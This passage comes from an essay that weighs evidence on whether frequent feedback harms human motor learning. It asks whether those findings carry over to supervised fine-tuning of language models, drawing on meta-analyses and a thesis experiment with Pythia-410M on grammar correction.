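| Meta-analysis | Size | During practice | Soon after practice | At least about a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marschall and colleagues | 40 studies | −0.21 (−0.40 to −0.02) | 0.15 (−0.05 to 0.35) | 0.22 (0.01 to 0.43) |
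| McKay and colleagues | 75 comparisons, 2,228 people | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Pre-registered analysis | 37 studies, 1,145 people | – | 0.06 | 0.21 |

An effect of 0.21 means that an average person in the reduced-feedback group would outperform about 58% of the full-feedback group. The pre-registered analysis tested whether this benefit grew between the two tests, as the guidance hypothesis is usually taken to imply. The benefit increased by 0.15, which was not significant (p = 0.47). The corresponding interval is roughly −0.26 to 0.56, so the data are compatible with either a substantial increase or no increase.

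The published studies probably also exaggerate the benefit. Marschall and colleagues excluded studies that reported too few of the necessary statistics, but counted how many of them supported the hypothesis. For tests at least a day later, 15 of the 25 included studies supported it, compared with 4 of the 23 excluded ones. Adding three studies with no effect would have lowered the average below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

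It is also unclear when less feedback helps. Marschall and colleagues found a benefit in artificial laboratory tasks (0.38 at the later test) and after more than 90 practice attempts (0.55), but no consistent pattern in sports. McKay and colleagues had more data and found that results varied widely between studies, but they could not link this variation to any feature of the studies.

The experiments were too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.21. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 350 people per group, but the comparisons McKay and colleagues collected averaged about 30 people in total. An experiment of that size would detect the effect about one time in ten.

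Claims about other ways of practising have had similar problems. After correcting for selective publication, McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) estimated the benefit of letting people control their own practice at 0.107, with an interval of 0.047 to 0.18. The benefit had seemed considerable before. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues re-examined research on motivation in learning movements and put the average study's chance of detecting the true effect at 6% (interval 5% to 13%), compared with the 5% chance of a significant result when there is no effect.

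These doubts are about how often to give feedback, not whether to give it. *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, by Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, combined 435 studies in education and found an average effect size of 0.48 in favour of feedback, though results varied widely between studies. Timing may also matter: a meta-analysis of learning from text, co-written by Sikkema-de Jong, found an overall effect size of 0.35, and feedback worked better straight after reading than during it. This gives some support for letting people finish before correcting them, but understanding a text is very different from working through the steps of a calculation.

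The claim that constant correction makes people learn less well is therefore unproven. There could still be a small effect on average, and a larger one in particular tasks.

### Reliance, or an unfamiliar test

If constant feedback does make people perform worse once it stops, the reason may be that they neglected their own senses, as the guidance hypothesis holds. A simpler explanation is that they have never done the task without feedback, whereas people who practised with less feedback have. Marschall and colleagues call this the specificity hypothesis, because it holds that what people learn is specific to the conditions in which they learned it.

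The researchers think their results fit better with the explanation that people were merely adjusting to the loss of feedback. In most of the conditions where reduced feedback helped, its advantage shrank between the early and the late test, which is consistent with such an adjustment. But the overall average advantage rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.22, so the evidence is mixed.

Brain imaging offers some support for the idea that learners come to rely on feedback. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues describe a study by Ronsse and colleagues in which people practised with either visual or auditory feedback. Visual feedback increased activity in certain sensory areas, and some of that increase remained when the feedback stopped. The auditory group showed less activity. This suggests that reliance depends on the kind of feedback, but the study did not compare different amounts of feedback.

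A test that restored the feedback could help separate the two explanations. If people trained with full feedback did well with it and badly without it, they would have learned to perform only when they had feedback. If they did badly either way, full feedback would have harmed the learning itself.

### Worked examples and useful mistakes

Two other findings about people often appear in the same argument. The first is that people, especially novices, learn more from studying worked examples (problems with every step of the solution written out) than from solving equivalent problems unaided. Arif summarises the research behind this, which goes back to Sweller and Cooper's 1985 work on algebra. The advantage shrinks as people become more skilled, and can reverse, because someone who could already solve the problem gains little from reading the steps. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal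 effect.

Novices do better with worked examples, which give the learner every step, and this complicates the warning against too much help. If the same were true of models, the right amount of help would depend on what the model could already do.

The other finding is that people benefit from making mistakes. Williams, Tremblay and Carnahan (2016), in *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, had 27 adults trace a winding curve with a motorised stylus. Whenever the hand strayed from the curve, the stylus pulled it back for nine people, pushed it further away for another nine, and applied no force for the rest. After each of the 100 practice attempts, everyone saw their line over the curve, so all three groups could see their errors.

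About a day later, with the motor off, learners whose errors the stylus had enlarged traced both the original curve and its mirror image more accurately than learners whose errors it had reduced. The advantage was no longer significant when Williams and colleagues also took speed into account. On the original curve, the group that had practised without any force fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. The experiment suggests that reducing errors teaches less than enlarging them, but it does not show that enlarging them is better than ordinary practice.

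Williams and colleagues also review contrary evidence. In some studies, people who began with easy versions of a task, and so made few mistakes, remembered it better and coped better when given a second task at the same time. Preventing errors by choosing easier problems may work differently from preventing them by guiding someone's hand.

### Where models differ from people

Even a firm result about people would apply to models only if models learned in a similar way, and ordinary SFT differs from human learning in several relevant ways.

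Experiments on people keep the number of attempts fixed and vary how many get feedback. Someone who makes 100 attempts with feedback on 50 can still learn from the other 50 by watching what happens. A model cannot do this in SFT, because an uncorrected attempt supplies no target and leaves the parameters unchanged. Halving the corrections therefore halves the training data. According to the guidance hypothesis, leaving some attempts uncorrected helps people learn because they can judge those attempts for themselves, but SFT has no equivalent of that judgement.

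People can also learn from the absence of a correction. Marschall and colleagues describe a putting experiment by Goodwin and Meeuwsen in which one group heard how far a putt had missed only if the error exceeded 10% of the distance. That group did best in later tests, although a group that heard about every putt did best during practice. The first group knew from silence that a putt was good enough. HG-DAgger, by contrast, leaves out of its training data any stretch where the supervisor lets the robot carry on, so the robot learns nothing from the supervisor's approval.

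The guidance hypothesis also depends on how people direct their attention and effort. A golfer can stop noticing the feel of a stroke because the coach will report the result anyway. SFT adjusts a model's parameters for every target token, and the model cannot reduce its effort. Williams and colleagues mention a putting experiment in which enlarging people's errors reduced their motivation. SFT has no counterpart to that loss of motivation, so frustration cannot explain a model's results.

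Finally, in ordinary SFT the model's input contains no corrections for it to rely on, so it doesn't seem to lose any support when it is given a new problem.

In training, a model has the correct earlier tokens to work from, but in use it does not. This covariate shift resembles learning to trace a curve with a stylus that always returns the hand to the line, then having to trace it unaided. DAgger addresses the shift by adding corrections where the model goes wrong, whereas the guidance hypothesis would suggest giving fewer corrections.

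Training can also produce something like reliance without a lapse of attention. If one part of the input predicts the target well, a model can reach a low loss by using that part and ignoring the rest. Lin and colleagues' models ignored a rule in the prompt because it had never changed. A model whose prompt always included an explanation of the correction could likewise come to depend on that explanation.

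### A model that depended on explanations

Arif tested this in a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, which trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, to correct grammatical errors in sentences written mostly by learners of English. The training set contained 19,892 sentences with corrections made by people. One version trained on these pairs alone. For the other, a program inserted an explanation between each faulty sentence and its correction.

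The program wrote the explanations from the known corrections. For "It's difficult answer at the question", the explanation was that the correction adds "to" to fix the verb form and removes "at" because it is unnecessary. The training loss covered only the corrected sentence, so the model learned to use explanations but not to write them.

Arif measured the share of the model's changes that were right (precision, *P*) and the share of the errors that it corrected (recall, *R*). The overall score gives more weight to precision, since a wrong change can spoil a good sentence:

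$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

The table shows results on 2,819 new sentences, averaged over ten training runs for each trained version.

| Training | Given at the test | Precision | Recall | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sentence | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.00 |
| Corrections | Sentence | 34.7% | 22.5% | 31.29 |
| Corrections with explanations | Sentence | 31.9% | 3.4% | 11.73 |
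| Corrections with explanations | Sentence and explanation | 66.4% | 56.7% | 64.17 |

When tested without explanations, the model trained with them corrected only about one error in 30. Its changes were right almost as often as those of the plainly trained model, so it mainly failed to detect errors. When Arif examined ten of its outputs on a separate set of sentences, nine were exact copies of the faulty sentence. During training, the explanation always identified what to change, so the model had little need to learn to find errors itself.

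The specificity hypothesis describes this result better than the guidance hypothesis does, though the result looks very like what the guidance hypothesis predicts. The model did well under its training conditions and badly when they changed, and its training had not prepared it for a sentence without an explanation.

Arif concludes that the model learned the task effectively but could not show it without the explanation. The score of 64.17 only weakly supports this, because the explanations gave away much of the answer. A model that can follow an instruction to add "to" and remove "at" has not necessarily learned to notice that the sentence needs either change. Arif also did not test the plainly trained model with explanations. It might have scored well with them too, and the high score would then be little evidence of what the training did.

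Arif's set-up also favoured dependence on the explanations. Arif kept the saved version of each model with the lowest loss on a separate set of sentences, and measured that loss with explanations present for the model trained with them. This selected the version that used explanations best, regardless of how well it performed without them. The dependence could be weaker in a larger model, or with explanations that described a general rule instead of the particular edit.

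Arif tested all the versions on the same sentences, so the comparison between them is fair. But the sentences came from a held-out part of the original training data, not the benchmark's official test, so the scores are not directly comparable with those of published systems. The sentences were new but of the same kind as those used in training. The untrained model and both trained versions scored close to chance on a separate test of common-sense reasoning, so that test can't be used to judge wider generalisation.

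Whether the training data puts explanations in the input or the target seems to matter a great deal. Arif's model received explanations as input, while An and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues trained models to write explanations or reasons as part of the target, and their models improved on tests that provided no such help. Song and colleagues also put critiques in the input, but their student model's unaided first attempts at the path puzzle did not get worse. The student practised first attempts throughout training and was rewarded for each, which may be what Arif's model lacked.

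### What is worth testing on models

The most promising hypothesis is that a model that always has help during training will do badly without it, and that including some training examples without help will reduce the damage. Arif suggests training on examples both with and without explanations. A fuller experiment would train models on the same sentences, with explanations for none, a third, two-thirds or all of them, then test every model both with and without explanations. Arif also suggests training the model to write its own explanation before the correction. The training and test formats would then match, but a wrong explanation could lead to a wrong correction.

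Goodwin and Meeuwsen's result suggests ignoring small errors. *SoFT* does something similar for single tokens, since it leaves the model's probabilities alone when the demonstrated token is probable enough. None of the experiments described here varied such a tolerance for corrections made by people. To test one, a person could mark which changes were important and which were matters of taste, and one student could train on all the changes and another on only the important ones.

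Research on worked examples suggests adjusting the help to the student's ability. A developer could supply full reasoning for problems the student model fails and bare answers for those it usually solves, changing which problems get which as the model improves. A test would need to compare this with a fixed mixture, using the same problems and number of training tokens. Bare answers may not be enough even on easy material, since Lin and colleagues' student models handled new card values far better after training on chains of thought.

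The work on mistakes raises the question of which mistakes to correct. Williams and colleagues' stylus pushed people into errors, much as the operators in RePO-VLA deliberately put a robot in bad situations. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that a student benefits more from corrections of errors it currently makes. Training one student on corrections of provoked errors and another on the same number of corrections of natural errors would test whether provoked errors are a good substitute.

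The warning that frequent correction makes a learner dependent is not a sound basis for predicting the effects of ordinary SFT. The effect is uncertain in people, and the proposed cause requires a learner that can judge its own uncorrected attempts and stops doing so. The human experiments also don't show how much to correct a model. For example, feedback on two-thirds of attempts worked best in Marco-Ahulló and colleagues' seesaw task, but that is no reason to correct two-thirds of a model's steps.
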